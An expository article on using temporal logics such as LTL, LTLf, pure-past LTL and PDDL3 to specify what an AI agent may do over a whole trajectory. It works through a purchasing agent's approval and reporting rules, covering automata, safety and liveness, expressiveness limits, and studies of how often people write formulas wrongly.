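# Specifying AI agent behaviour with temporal logic over whole trajectories

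## Trajectories, events and final-state goals

Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for statements whose truth depends on time. Ordinary propositional logic can express that a purchase has an approval and a payment, and temporal logic can also express that the approval came first, that a report will follow, or that some condition holds at every moment. A philosopher devised the first of these languages in the 1950s, and computer scientists took them up in the 1970s to reason about programs. Researchers in automated planning, a branch of AI where a program works out a sequence of actions that will reach a goal, later used them to state goals. These languages are now also used to state what an AI agent may and may not do while it works.

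An agent here is any system that chooses one action after another to carry out a task, such as a planner, a robot controller that learned by trial and error, or a language model that calls software tools. People usually specify a task by its result, such as the parcel being in London or the report being on the server. But many instructions concern how the agent reaches that result. For example, an agent that buys supplies for an office must follow two rules. It must not pay before the purchase is approved, and it must report every payment to the accounts department. The possible events are approval (*a*), payment (*p*) and the report to accounts (*r*).

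### States, trajectories and traces

A state describes the situation at one moment, in as much detail as the task needs. An action is something the agent does that leads from one state to the next. The trajectory of a run is the full sequence *s*₀, *α*₁, *s*₁, *α*₂, *s*₂, …, *α*ₙ, *s*ₙ, where *s*₀ is the starting state, *α*₁ is the first action and *s*₁ is the state that follows it. Many authors keep only the states and call the sequence a path or an execution. *The Temporal Logic of Programs* (Pnueli, 1977) models a program as a set of states, an initial state, and a relation that specifies which states may follow which. An execution is a sequence of states that obeys the relation. Pnueli noted that the model fits anything that changes in discrete steps, including programs that drive robots.

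A real trajectory contains far more detail than any requirement covers, such as the wording of each email, the account balance and the time of day. To apply a formula to it, one first chooses a few atomic propositions, which are basic statements that are either true or false at each step. A labelling function then specifies which of them are true at each step. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Logic* (1999), a labelling assigns to each instant the set of atomic propositions true at that instant. Alechina and Logan's *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning and Temporal Logic* gives the same information with a function that assigns to each proposition the set of states in which it is true.

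Applying the labelling function to every step of a trajectory gives a trace, which is a list of sets of propositions. If the only propositions are *a*, *p* and *r*, and the purchasing agent obtains approval, browses a catalogue, pays and reports, the trace is {*a*}, { }, {*p*}, {*r*}. The second set is empty because none of the three propositions describes browsing.

A temporal logic formula is true or false of a trace, so two trajectories with the same trace satisfy the same formulas. If *p* records that a payment went out and no proposition records the amount, no formula over *a*, *p* and *r* can set a spending limit. The choice of propositions and the code that assigns them therefore determine much of what a specification can achieve.

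### Two runs with one final state

Classical planning is the simplest setting in which to see why the course of a run matters. A classical planning problem has four parts:

- a set of fluents, which are facts that actions can change. A state is the set of fluents that are true in it, and all the others are false;
- an initial state;
- a set of actions, each with preconditions (fluents that must be true before the action can take place) and effects (fluents that the action makes true or false);
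- a final-state goal, a condition on the fluents that must hold when the plan ends.

If an action's preconditions all hold in state *s*, the next state is *s* with the fluents the action makes false removed and those it makes true added. A plan solves the problem if each action's preconditions hold when it is executed and the last state *s*ₙ satisfies the goal. The classical model also assumes that the planner knows the initial state, that every action has exactly its stated effects, and that only the plan's actions change the state.

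The purchasing agent's state has three fluents, *approved*, *paid* and *reported*, all false at the start. The actions approve, pay and report each make the corresponding fluent true. None of the actions has a precondition, since the bank will carry out a payment whether or not a manager has approved it. The goal is that all three fluents are true. In a real office someone else usually gives the approval, so treating it as one of the agent's actions is a simplification. Dastani, van Riemsdijk and Winikoff (2011), in *Rich Goal Types in Agent Programming*, discuss a similar case, in which a personal assistant must not book travel until the budget is approved. They point out that the assistant may have its own plans for getting the budget approved, or may only be able to wait.

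Now compare a run in which the agent gets approval, pays and reports with one in which it pays, gets approval afterwards and reports.

| After step | Fluents true in run *a-p-r* | Fluents true in run *p-a-r* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none |
| 1 | *approved* | *paid* |
| 2 | *approved*, *paid* | *approved*, *paid* |
| 3 | *approved*, *paid*, *reported* | *approved*, *paid*, *reported* |

The left-hand run obeys both rules. The right-hand run breaks the first rule at its first step, but both runs end in the same state. A final-state goal tests only *s*ₙ, so it must either accept both runs, including the violation, or reject both, including the only proper way to do the job. A more complicated goal does not help, because any condition on the three fluents has a single value in a given state.

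All six possible orders of the three events end with the three fluents true, but only *a-p-r* satisfies both rules. In *r-a-p*, for instance, the agent files its report before there is any payment to report, so the later payment goes unreported even though *reported* is true at the end.

Making *approved* a precondition of pay would enforce this one rule in the planner's model, since the planner would never produce *p-a-r*, but it would misdescribe the world. Unapproved payments would be impossible in the model when they are really only forbidden, so anyone using the model to examine what an agent did could not represent the violation. *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3* (Gerevini and Long, 2006) distinguishes what is impossible from what is forbidden. PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, is used to state problems in planning competitions, and the paper lets the author of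 a domain specify conditions that every valid plan must respect even though they are not physical limits, such as legal constraints and operating procedures. Preconditions also cannot express the duty to report, which arises with the payment and falls due afterwards, because a precondition concerns only the state in which an action takes place. It can hold a payment back until something has happened, but it cannot oblige the agent to do something later.

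Many requirements apply to an agent's whole trajectory, not only its final state. Gerevini and Long give the examples of a fragile block that must never have anything on top of it and a preference that no truck visit any destination more than once. Dastani and colleagues add the example of booking a meeting, where the user wants the meeting not only to be entered in everyone's diary but to stay there until it takes place. Pnueli had earlier observed that in realistic situations a program must do more than terminate with a satisfactory result. It must also take no illegal step on the way, such as dividing by zero, a requirement he called "clean execution".

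A trajectory requirement, which planning researchers call a temporally extended goal, is a condition on the whole trajectory. It usually accompanies a final-state goal, because an agent could satisfy a rule against paying before approval by never buying anything. For this reason, Dastani and colleagues expect the budget rule to go with a separate goal of booking the travel.

### Events and facts

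The table above shows that a trace of fluents is enough to tell *a-p-r* from *p-a-r*, because after one step the second run is in a state where *paid* is true and *approved* is false. Some other runs cannot be distinguished this way. Suppose that after completing *a-p-r*, the agent pays again without a report in one run and receives a superfluous second approval in another. Since *paid* and *approved* are already true, the fourth step changes no fluent in either run. The two sequences of states are therefore identical, although the first run contains an unreported payment. The event traces, {*a*}, {*p*}, {*r*}, {*p*} and {*a*}, {*p*}, {*r*}, {*a*}, differ at the last step.

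The difference is that *paid* is a fact that persists once it is true, while *p* is an event, true only at the step where a payment occurs, so it can be true several times in one run. Dastani and colleagues allow both kinds, with propositions about the world and propositions of the form done(*x*), which record that the agent has performed action *x*. Gerevini and Long acknowledged the value of propositions about the occurrence of actions but left them out of PDDL3, where constraints can refer only to states. To catch the second payment in PDDL3, an author has to record the event in the state, for example with a fluent *unreported* that pay makes true and report makes false. Planners also use fluents that only record something about the past to turn a trajectory requirement back into a final-state goal.

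The event reading is the natural one for the purchasing agent, because "report every payment" refers to individual payments, not to the lasting fact that the office has paid.

### Finite automata

To check the order of events, a program must remember something about earlier events. A finite automaton is the standard mathematical device for doing this with a fixed amount of memory. It has a finite set of states, including a start state, and reads a sequence of symbols one at a time. A transition rule gives the next state for each combination of current state and symbol. Some states are accepting, and the automaton accepts a sequence if it is in an accepting state when the sequence ends.

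Consider the event log of a washing machine. The symbols are start, stop and open (for the door), and the rule is that nobody may open the door while the drum turns and that every cycle must finish. Three automaton states are enough, with Idle as both the start state and the only accepting state:

| Current state | start | stop | open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | Running | Idle | Idle |
| Running | Running | Idle | Fault |
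| Fault | Fault | Fault | Fault |

The automaton accepts the log "start, stop, open" because it moves to Running, returns to Idle and stays there. It rejects "start, open, stop" because it moves to Running, then to Fault, and stays there. The two logs contain the same three events, but the automaton distinguishes them because its state after each event summarises the events read so far. A log that ends after "start" leaves the automaton in Running. The automaton does not accept that log, but would if "stop" came next, whereas no continuation leads out of Fault.

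An automaton's states, such as Idle, Running and Fault, record what has happened so far, not the current state of the world. A washing machine that has gone through a Fault can look exactly like one that has not. No finite automaton can check, for logs of every length, whether there were as many starts as stops, because the difference between the two counts can grow beyond any fixed number of states. Known algorithms turn a temporal formula over finite traces into an automaton that accepts exactly the traces on which the formula is true.

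### From tense logic to planning goals

The New Zealand logician Arthur Prior invented tense logic, the ancestor of all these languages. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arthur Prior* (1996), he presented a developed system in a lecture in Wellington in August 1954, and his book *Time and Modality* brought it to a wider audience in 1957. Prior started from an ancient view, which he had come across in his reading on medieval logic, that "Socrates is sitting down" is a complete proposition, true at some times and false at others. He added operators such as "it will be the case that" and "it has been the case that" to ordinary logic. He was motivated mostly by the problem of free will and whether the future is open. He took little interest in computing, though he remarked in 1967 that a logic of discrete time would suit the workings of a digital computer.

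Amir Pnueli brought temporal logic into computer science in 1977. People sometimes wrongly credit him with inventing it, but he had learned of it from a 1971 textbook by Nicholas Rescher and Alasdair Urquhart. Earlier methods for proving programs correct compared a program's starting state with its final state. *Time of Time* (2010) recounts that these methods did not work for operating systems and communication protocols, which ideally never halt and so have no final state. Pnueli's example specification for an operating system was that whenever a request arrives, the system eventually grants it. The instruction "Report every payment" has the same form.

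Plans end, unlike operating systems, but planning researchers also looked beyond the final state because they cared how a plan got there. In the late 1990s Fahiem Bacchus and Froduald Kabanza proposed that a goal should describe the acceptable sequences of states, and that a plan is correct if carrying it out produces one of them. *Plan Constraints and Preferences in PDDL3* (Gerevini and Long, 2005) brought the idea into the common planning language, PDDL, in a new version prepared for the fifth International Planning Competition. The competition's page lists two main novelties, trajectory constraints and soft goals, which a valid plan may leave unmet. The trajectory constraints have the same basic interpretation as in TLPlan, Bacchus and Kabanza's planner. In earlier versions of PDDL a plan was valid if its last state satisfied the goal, whereas in PDDL3 the whole sequence of states has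 to satisfy it. The old kind of goal is now a special case, written with the operator "at end".

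## The temporal languages and what they can say

Pnueli brought linear temporal logic (LTL) into computer science, and most of the languages used in planning to state trajectory requirements are variants of it. "Linear" means that every moment has a single future, just as every step of a trace has a single next step. LTL extends propositional logic with operators that refer to later steps. The variants differ in whether traces are finite and whether the operators refer to later or earlier steps.

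### The operators of LTL

An LTL formula consists of atomic propositions, the usual connectives (¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or", → for "if … then") and two temporal operators, X ("next") and U ("until"). It has a truth value at every step of a trace. Number the steps from 0, and let τᵢ be the set of propositions true at step *i*. Then, for any formulas φ and ψ:

- a proposition *q* is true at step *i* if *q* belongs to τᵢ;
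- ¬φ is true at step *i* if φ is false there, and φ ∧ ψ is true if both parts are true there;
- X φ is true at step *i* if φ is true at step *i* + 1;
- φ U ψ is true at step *i* if ψ is true at some step *j*, with *j* at or after *i*, and φ is true at every step from *i* up to but not including *j*.

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at step 0. Three more operators are abbreviations:

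- F φ ("eventually φ") stands for true U φ. It means that φ is true now or at some later step.
- G φ ("always φ") stands for ¬F ¬φ. It means that φ is true now and at every later step.
- φ W ψ ("φ weak until ψ") stands for (φ U ψ) ∨ G φ. It differs from U in that ψ may never come, in which case φ has to stay true throughout.

Bauer and Haslum's *LTL Goal Specifications Revisited*, a study of LTL as a goal language for planners, starts from the same two temporal operators and derives the others.

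### The purchasing agent's rules

The rule against paying before approval becomes ¬*p* W *a*, which means that no payment occurs before an approval. The rule that the agent must report every payment becomes G(*p* → F *r*), which means that whenever there is a payment, there is a report at that step or later. The approval rule needs W because ¬*p* U *a* requires an eventual approval, so it is false of a run in which the agent buys nothing and nobody approves anything, even though such a run breaks no rule.

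Both shapes are common in office procedures. *Linear Temporal Logics on Finite Traces*, a set of university lecture slides by Patrizi, lists them as "precedence" and "response" among the main patterns of Declare, a collection of ready-made formulas for describing business processes. Declare assumes that only one activity happens per step. Without that assumption, a run that starts with {*a*, *p*} also satisfies the approval rule, because U puts no condition on *p* at the step where *a* occurs. The formula ¬*p* W (*a* ∧ ¬*p*) excludes that run because it requires the approval to come at an earlier step than the purchase. The purchasing agent does one thing at a time, so the two versions agree on all its runs.

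Consider three of those runs.

The run *a-p-r* satisfies both rules. The approval comes at step 0, so no payment can precede it and ¬*p* U *a* is true. The reporting rule requires *p* → F *r* to be true at every step. It is true at steps 0 and 2 because they contain no payment, and at step 1 because the report at step 2 follows the payment.

In *p-a-r*, the payment at step 0 comes before the approval at step 1, so ¬*p* U *a* is false. The payment also makes G ¬*p* false, so both halves of the weak until fail and the run breaks the approval rule. The run satisfies the reporting rule because the report at step 2 follows the payment.

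In *a-p-r-p*, the agent pays a second time after its report. The approval rule is true as in *a-p-r*. The reporting rule works out like this:

| Step | Event | F *r* | *p* → F *r* | G(*p* → F *r*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | *a* | true | true | false |
| 1 | *p* | true | true | false |
| 2 | *r* | true | true | false |
| 3 | *p* | false | false | false |

The implication fails only at step 3, but G requires it to hold at the current step and every later one, so G is false at every step from 0 to 3. If the run had continued and a report had followed at step 4, every entry in the table would be true. The verdict therefore depends on where the trace ends, which LTL in its original form does not address because its traces never end.

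### Traces that end

The standard definition of LTL assumes an infinite trace, which suits an operating system but not a plan or an office errand. LTL over finite traces, or LTLf, has the same syntax. The definitions of U, F and G need no change, provided that "some step" means a step in the trace. X φ means that there is a next step and φ is true at it. The last step has no successor, so X φ is false there for every φ, which means that X *r* and X ¬*r* are both false.

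¬X φ and X ¬φ are equivalent on infinite traces but not on finite ones. LTLf therefore has a second operator, weak next, written N φ. It is short for ¬X ¬φ and means that φ is true at the next step if there is one. For a rule such as "report immediately after each payment", a run in which the agent pays and then stops violates G(*p* → X *r*) but satisfies G(*p* → N *r*), so the weak version lets the agent avoid reporting by stopping. The formula ¬X true, which authors abbreviate as *last*, is true only at the last step.

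Some familiar formulas change meaning on finite traces. On an infinite trace, G F *p* ("always eventually *p*") means that *p* is true infinitely often. On a finite trace, F *p* must be true at every step, including the last, where no later steps remain and *p* itself must be true. Conversely, if *p* is true at the last step, F *p* is true at every step. G F *p* therefore means only that *p* is true at the last step, which is an ordinary final-state goal. F G *p* ("from some point on, always *p*") reduces to the same condition. Patrizi concludes that nesting "always" and "eventually" directly inside one another has no useful meaning in LTLf. For example, an agent can satisfy G F *inbox empty* by having an empty inbox at the end, even if it doesn't clear its inbox regularly.

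A subtler case in the same slides combines two response rules. Suppose an office wants every payment to be followed by a new approval, and every approval by a payment: G(*p* → F *a*) ∧ G(*a* → F *p*). An infinite trace can satisfy both rules by alternating payments and approvals forever. If only one event can happen at a time, a finite trace can satisfy them only by containing no payments or approvals, because the last payment or approval would have no response.

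Planners often avoid a new logic by using a method that goes back to Bacchus and Kabanza. They take the finite sequence of states that a plan produces, repeat its last state forever, and apply ordinary LTL to the resulting infinite trace. Bauer and Haslum study this reading and defend it as a natural consequence of the planning assumption that only the plan's actions change the world, so the world stays as it is when the actions stop. The reading also preserves every equivalence between formulas that holds in ordinary LTL, because the extended traces are a subset of the infinite ones. A program can therefore rewrite formulas by the usual laws, including the equivalence of ¬X φ and X ¬φ, which fails in LTLf.

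Bauer and Haslum prove that the two readings agree on every formula that contains neither kind of "next". The purchasing agent's two rules contain neither, so the readings agree on them. With X, the readings can differ even on a trace of one state. X *q* is false in LTLf because there is no next step, but under repetition it is true if *q* is true in that state.

Extending a finite run by repeating its last step for ever is easier to defend when the steps record states than when they record events, which do not persist. Consider the rule that the agent must never pay at two successive steps, G(*p* → ¬X *p*), and a run that ends with its only payment. Under LTLf the run obeys the rule, as one would expect. If the last step is repeated for ever, the single payment becomes an endless series of payments, and the run violates the rule. LTLf is therefore the safer choice for traces of events.

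Under both readings, every formula is either true or false on a finite trace, which suits a run that has ended. For a run still in progress, researchers use logics with a third value for formulas that later steps could still make true or false. Some runs have no planned end, such as those of a purchasing service that handles orders year after year. *LTLf+ and PPLTL+* (2024) extends finite-trace logics to such runs by applying their formulas to the finite prefixes of an infinite trace. For example, a formula can require that infinitely many of those prefixes end with no payment outstanding. *Infinite Trace Objectives with Finite Trace Techniques* (2026) translates every LTL formula into this extended language, so methods for finite traces can also be used for infinite ones.

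### Formulas about the past

Many rules are easier to state by looking back. Whether a payment is permissible depends on what has already happened, and "there has been an approval" is closer to how people put it than "no payment until an approval". Pure-past LTL has only operators of this kind:

- Y φ ("yesterday φ") is true at step *i* if there is a previous step and φ is true at it;
- φ S ψ ("φ since ψ") is true at step *i* if ψ was true at some step *k*, at or before *i*, and φ has been true at every step after *k* up to and including *i*;
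- O φ ("once φ") stands for true S φ and means that φ is true now or was at some earlier step;
- H φ ("historically φ") stands for ¬O ¬φ and means that φ is true now and was at every earlier step.

A trace satisfies a pure-past formula if the formula, which can refer to any earlier step, is true at the last step. De Giacomo, Di Stasio and colleagues, in *Pure-Past Linear Temporal and Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, give this example for a robot that has finished its task and stayed in clean areas since its decontamination: *TaskDone* ∧ (*InCleanArea* S *Decontaminated*).

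The approval rule becomes H(*p* → O *a*), which means that at every step so far, if there was a payment, there was an approval at that step or before. It holds on exactly the same traces as ¬*p* W *a*, since both require the first approval to come no later than the first payment.

The reporting rule can also be checked by looking back from the last step, because by then any report that came after a payment is in the past. A run breaks the rule if there was a payment without a report at some step and there has been no report since. In symbols, that is (¬*r*) S (*p* ∧ ¬*r*). The rule is the negation of this, ¬((¬*r*) S (*p* ∧ ¬*r*)). At the end of *a-p-r-p*, the formula inside the negation is true because the payment at step 3 is unreported, so the run breaks the rule, as the table above shows.

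Swapping each future operator for its past counterpart is not a correct way to translate one form into the other. Applied to G(*p* → F *r*), the swap gives H(*p* → O *r*), which means that a report came before every payment. De Giacomo and colleagues prove that the swapped formula is true of a trace exactly when the original is true of the trace read backwards.

Past operators also suit rules that require a new approval for each payment. The approval rule allows a run in which one approval precedes ten payments. An office that wants a new approval each time can adapt a formula that De Giacomo and colleagues use for buying a new ticket before every bus ride: H(*p* → Y(¬*p* S *a*)). Each payment must have an earlier approval, with no other payment between the two. The run *a-p-p* fails at its second payment because the first payment comes between it and the only approval.

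Pure-past formulas have a property that makes them convenient for machines. Bonassi, De Giacomo and colleagues, in *Planning for Temporally Extended Goals in Pure-Past Linear Temporal Logic*, rest their planning method on the equivalence

φ S ψ ≡ ψ ∨ (φ ∧ Y(φ S ψ)).

The value of "since" at the current step depends only on the propositions true now and the value of the same formula one step earlier. For the reporting rule, let *u* be the value of (¬*r*) S (*p* ∧ ¬*r*), so that *u* means "a payment is outstanding". Then *u* is true now if there is no report now and either there is a payment now or *u* was true at the previous step, so tracking *u* takes one bit of memory instead of a record of the whole run. Along *a-p-r-p*, the values of *u* are false, true, false, true.

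### Equal power at very different prices

Pure-past LTL and LTLf can express exactly the same requirements, because each is exactly as expressive as first-order logic over finite traces. De Giacomo and colleagues derive this from older results. In this first-order logic, "for all" and "there is" range over the steps of a trace, and a symbol for "earlier than" gives their order.

The best known method for translating between LTLf and pure-past formulas produces a formula whose size is at most triply exponential in the size of the original. A bound of the form 2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2ⁿ is 65,536 for *n* = 2 and has 78 digits for *n* = 3. The method has three stages, each adding an exponential. It turns the pure-past formula into a finite automaton, builds an automaton for the same traces read backwards, and then turns that automaton into a formula. Nobody knows whether growth this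 steep is unavoidable. Artale, Geatti and colleagues (2025) proved in *Succinctness issues for LTLf and safety and cosafety fragments of LTL* that it is at least exponential in both directions. For some requirements the shortest LTLf formula is exponentially longer than a pure-past one, and for others the reverse is true.

The choice of language affects how much computation a method needs, because most methods first turn the formula into an automaton. In the worst case, the automaton is exponentially larger than the formula for pure-past formulas and doubly exponentially larger for LTLf formulas. An automaton reads the trace from the start, and at each step the value of every part of a pure-past formula is already settled. It therefore needs only one bit of memory per part, which gives at most 2ⁿ states for *n* parts. The parts of an LTLf formula refer to steps still to come, so the automaton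 has to track which combinations of future events would still make the formula true, and this can take far more states.

The saving applies only to requirements written in pure-past form from the outset, because translating from LTLf can more than cancel it. Many rules about agents are easy to write this way. Artale and colleagues note that the typical planning requirement, to reach a goal while always obeying a safety rule, has the short pure-past form *goal* ∧ H *rule*.

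### The PDDL3 operators

PDDL3 has ten fixed operators that an author fills in with conditions on states, rather than the full language of LTLf or pure-past LTL. *Handling PDDL3.0 State Trajectory Constraints with Temporal Landmarks* (Marzal, Babli and colleagues, 2017) goes through the operators' definitions one by one, and Bauer and Haslum give LTL equivalents for all except "at end". The operators are written in LTLf as follows, where α and β are conditions on a single state and *n* and *m* are numbers of steps.

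| PDDL3 operator | LTLf formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| at end α | F(*last* ∧ α) | α is true in the final state |
| always α | G α | α is true in every state |
| sometime α | F α | α is true in at least one state |
| at-most-once α | G(α → (α W G ¬α)) | α is true during at most one unbroken stretch |
| sometime-after α β | G(α → F β) | whenever α is true, β is true then or later |
| sometime-before α β | ¬α W (¬α ∧ β) | if α is ever true, β was true at an earlier step |
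| within *n* α | α ∨ X α ∨ X X α ∨ …, up to *n* nexts | α is true at some step up to step *n* |
| always-within *n* α β | G(α → (β ∨ X β ∨ …)), up to *n* nexts | whenever α is true, β is true at most *n* steps later |
| hold-during *n* *m* α | N…N α for each number of nexts from *n* to *m* − 1 | α is true from step *n* until just before step *m* |
| hold-after *n* α | N…N G α, with *n* nexts | α is true from step *n* onwards |

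The formulas in the last two rows use weak next, so a plan that ends before step *n* satisfies them trivially. Bauer and Haslum use ordinary next and repeat the last state, so such a plan passes only if α is true in its final state.

The approval rule can be written directly with the operator "sometime-before", with *paid* for α and *approved* for β. The constraint "sometime-after *paid* *reported*" does not capture the reporting rule, because PDDL3 constraints apply only to facts. In the run *r-a-p*, *reported* is already true when *paid* becomes true, so the run satisfies the constraint although nobody reported the payment. With the extra fluent *unreported* from the previous section, the rule can be written as "at end ¬*unreported*".

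PDDL3 does not allow these operators to be nested. Bauer and Haslum state a rule that a lift passenger who wants to go up must travel only upwards after boarding. The rule nests an "until" inside an "always", and no PDDL3 operator has that form. PDDL3 can still express constraints that no plan can satisfy. Together, "sometime-after α ¬α" and "sometime-after ¬α α" require α to keep changing value forever, but a finite plan must end with α either true or false.

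### Safety and liveness

Anyone watching an agent at work can tell that it has broken the approval rule as soon as it pays without approval, because nothing it does afterwards can undo the violation. If the agent has paid but not yet reported, it can still comply with the reporting rule.

Computer scientists call a requirement of the first kind a safety property. Informally, it means that something bad never happens. Precisely, every infinite trace that violates the property has a finite beginning after which no continuation satisfies it. For ¬*p* W *a*, that beginning ends with the first unapproved payment. A liveness property informally means that something good eventually happens. Precisely, every finite beginning has some continuation that satisfies the property. G(*p* → F *r*) is a liveness property because, after any finite beginning, the agent can satisfy it by filing a report and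 never paying again.

Some requirements combine safety and liveness. For example, ¬*p* U *a* is equivalent to (¬*p* W *a*) ∧ F *a*, where the weak until is a safety property and F *a* is a liveness property. The washing machine's rule also combines them. Fault marks a breach of its safety part, and Running marks a requirement that the machine can still meet.

As Artale and colleagues set out, every safety property that LTL can express can be written as G α, where α is a pure-past formula. A program can therefore check a safety property by testing, at each step, a condition on what has happened so far. For the approval rule the condition is *p* → O *a*, and a program that controls the payment system can test it before allowing a payment. Such a program cannot enforce a liveness property by refusing an action, because no single action violates it.

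A deadline removes this difficulty. The rule that a report must follow each payment within two steps, G(*p* → (*r* ∨ X *r* ∨ X X *r*)), is a safety property, because if no report has appeared by the second step after a payment, nothing later can undo the violation. The end of a run has a similar effect. Once the agent has finished, every payment without a report definitely violates G(*p* → F *r*), so the natural time to check an agent's outstanding duties is when it declares its task complete.

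### What formulas about one trace cannot express

The reporting rule is true of *a-p-p-r*, in which one report follows two payments. If the accounts department wants a separate report for each payment, it might ask for as many reports as payments. No LTLf formula can express that, because no finite automaton can compare the two counts, just as none can compare the washing machine's starts and stops. LTLf can express a fixed limit. An author can forbid a fourth payment with a formula that nests four occurrences of *p*, though a higher limit needs a longer formula. Often the author can also avoid counting. Declare's "alternate response" pattern, which for the purchasing agent is G(*p* → X(¬*p* U *r*)), requires a report after each payment and before any further payment.

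LTLf also cannot do some counting that a finite automaton can. For example, a two-state automaton can check whether the number of payments is even by switching state at each payment. No LTLf formula can check this, because LTLf expresses only the star-free languages, which are just some of the languages that finite automata recognise. The slides *LTL can be more succinct* describe an extension of LTL that adds this ability, with formulas that count, modulo a fixed number, the steps at which something has been true.

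Linear dynamic logic on finite traces, LDLf, goes further and covers everything that a finite automaton can check, the so-called regular languages. It places regular expressions, the search patterns familiar from text editors, inside temporal operators. The formula ⟨ρ⟩φ means that some stretch of the trace from the current step matches the pattern ρ and leads to a point where φ is true, and [ρ]φ means that every matching stretch leads to such a point. An even number of payments is then

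⟨(¬*p*∗; *p*; ¬*p*∗; *p*)∗; ¬*p*∗⟩ *end*

where ∗ means "any number of times, including none", the semicolon means "followed by", and *end* is true only when the trace is over. The extra power is cheap in one respect: De Giacomo and colleagues give the same worst-case bound on the size of the automaton for LDLf as for LTLf. The price is readability, and few people would rather write the formula above than the sentence it encodes.

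LTL also has no measure of clock time, because X counts steps, and a step may last a second or a week. "Report within two steps" matches "report within two days" only if every step takes a day. Bauer and Haslum point out that the PDDL3 operators with time limits have LTL equivalents only when each step lasts one unit of time, and none when actions have their own durations. Requirements about clock time need metric temporal logic, which attaches intervals to operators, so that F with the interval [0, 48] means "within 48 hours". Signal temporal logic adds conditions on quantities that vary continuously, such as a robot's speed or a room's temperature.

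A formula of any of these kinds is either true or false of a trace and contains no probabilities. The requirement "at most one run in a thousand may include an unapproved payment" limits how often an agent produces certain traces, so no single trace can satisfy or break it. Researchers who need probabilities usually put them in the model of the world and leave the formula unchanged. For example, *Solving MDPs with LTLf+ and PPLTL+ Temporal Objectives* (2025) uses such formulas as objectives in Markov decision processes, models in which each action leads to various next states with given probabilities.

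Finally, a trace records only what happened, not what could have happened. Patrizi illustrates this with the preconditions of actions. LTLf can express that if an action occurs, its precondition was true just before. It cannot express that whenever the precondition is true, the action is possible, because a trace in which the action never occurs doesn't show whether it was possible. For the same reason, no LTLf formula can require that the accounts department always be able to cancel a payment. A run in which nobody tried to cancel looks the same whether or not cancelling would have worked. That requirement needs a logic that covers the different ways a run could continue, just as requirements that compare one run with another need logics over several traces.

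## From an instruction to the right formula

Formulas have exact meanings, but the instructions people give to agents often do not. Several formulas fit an instruction such as "get approval before paying", so somebody has to choose one. Planners and checking programs then apply whichever formula they receive, and if it is the wrong one, an agent can satisfy it and still do something nobody wanted.

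### Three readings of one instruction

Three writers might translate "get approval before paying" as follows:

- **Mandatory approval**, ¬*p* U *a*. An approval must occur, and no payment may come before it.
- **Standing approval**, ¬*p* W *a*. This is the approval rule from the previous section, under which one approval covers all later payments.
- **Approval per payment**, (¬*p* W *a*) ∧ G(*p* → N(¬*p* W *a*)). Each payment needs a new approval. When events happen one at a time, this is equivalent to the pure-past formula from the previous section, H(*p* → Y(¬*p* S *a*)).

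Four short runs show where they differ:

| Run | Mandatory approval | Standing approval | Approval per payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a-p-r* | true | true | true |
| *p-a-r* | false | false | false |
| no events | false | true | true |
| *a-p-p* | true | true | false |

The run without events distinguishes mandatory approval from the other two readings, and *a-p-p* distinguishes approval per payment from the other two. The obvious tests, a proper run (*a-p-r*) and one with the order reversed (*p-a-r*), don't distinguish any of the readings, so a writer who tried only those would find that all three formulas work.

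If the agent finds the supply cupboard full and has nothing to buy, mandatory approval still requires it to get a manager to approve something before it can finish. Standing approval suits a monthly subscription, but for separate purchases it lets one signature in January cover everything the agent buys in December.

Even requiring a new approval before each payment may not be what the office means. If a manager approves two orders in the morning and the agent pays for both in the afternoon, the run is *a-a-p-p*. The formula is false for this run, because no approval comes between the two payments. The office probably wants each payment to have its own approval, regardless of when other orders are approved or paid for. The propositions *a* and *p* cannot express that, because they do not identify which order was approved or paid for. With separate propositions for each order, the rule becomes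 ¬*p*₁ W *a*₁ for the first order, ¬*p*₂ W *a*₂ for the second, and so on.

### How well people read and write formulas

The study in *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) began after a roboticist made a mistake while introducing LTL in a research talk, and an audience that knew some LTL did not spot it. The researchers collected candidate errors from 90 students on a logic course in 2020. They then tested for these errors in 57 students in 2021, 29 researchers who already knew LTL, and 11 students who thought aloud while working in 2022. Participants judged whether a trace satisfies a formula, translated formulas into English, and wrote formulas for English sentences about simple systems such as a panel of three coloured lights.

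A written formula counted as correct if it was logically equivalent to the intended one. The 2021 students got 47% of their formulas wrong, the researchers 28% and the 2022 students 47%. Going from formula to English was easier, with error rates of 23%, 15% and 24%.

One common mistake concerns the difference between mandatory and standing approval. Half of the 2021 students and nine of the 11 in 2022 thought "until" allows its second part never to happen. Someone with this misconception would write ¬*p* U *a* and believe that it allows a run with no approval and no payment. When students wrote formulas, their most frequent error was leaving out an "always". For the reporting rule, this means writing *p* → F *r* instead of G(*p* → F *r*). Without G, the formula applies only to the first step, so the run *a-p* satisfies it even though the payment goes unreported.

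Some wrong answers came from ambiguity in the English sentences. By "Blue will turn on", Greenman and colleagues meant that the blue light is on now or later, but some participants wrote a formula that requires the light to be off first and then on. The graders labelled such answers "reasonable variants". They found 18 in the students' answers from 2021 but only one in the researchers' answers, possibly because the questions had been reworded.

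Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, extended the work to LTLf. They surveyed two successive classes on a British university course about self-programming agents and the attendees of a symposium on finite-trace logics in AI. They also surveyed American students who were new to temporal logic, who answered questions about ordinary LTL. The table gives the share of wrong answers:

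| Task | Course, 2023 | Course, 2024 | Symposium | Beginners, first survey | Beginners, second survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge whether a trace satisfies a formula | 2% | 3% | 8% | 27% | 20% |
| Describe a formula in English | 16% | 16% | 20% | 48% | 39% |
| Write a formula | 21% | 25% | 34% | 66% | 63% |

The groups answered different selections of questions and the researchers were short of time, so the table doesn't show that students know more than researchers. Within every group, though, judging a single trace was the easiest of the three tasks and writing a formula the hardest.

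One sentence in the survey was "Red is on exactly once", and 14 people wrote a formula of the form F(*red* ∧ X G ¬*red*). This formula requires a moment when red is on and after which it is never on again, but it allows red to be on before that moment. The corresponding formula for "pay exactly once" is F(*p* ∧ N G ¬*p*), which uses weak next (N) so that the payment may be the last event. On a finite trace it is true whenever there is any payment, because no payment follows the last one. A correct formula is ¬*p* U (*p* ∧ N G ¬*p*).

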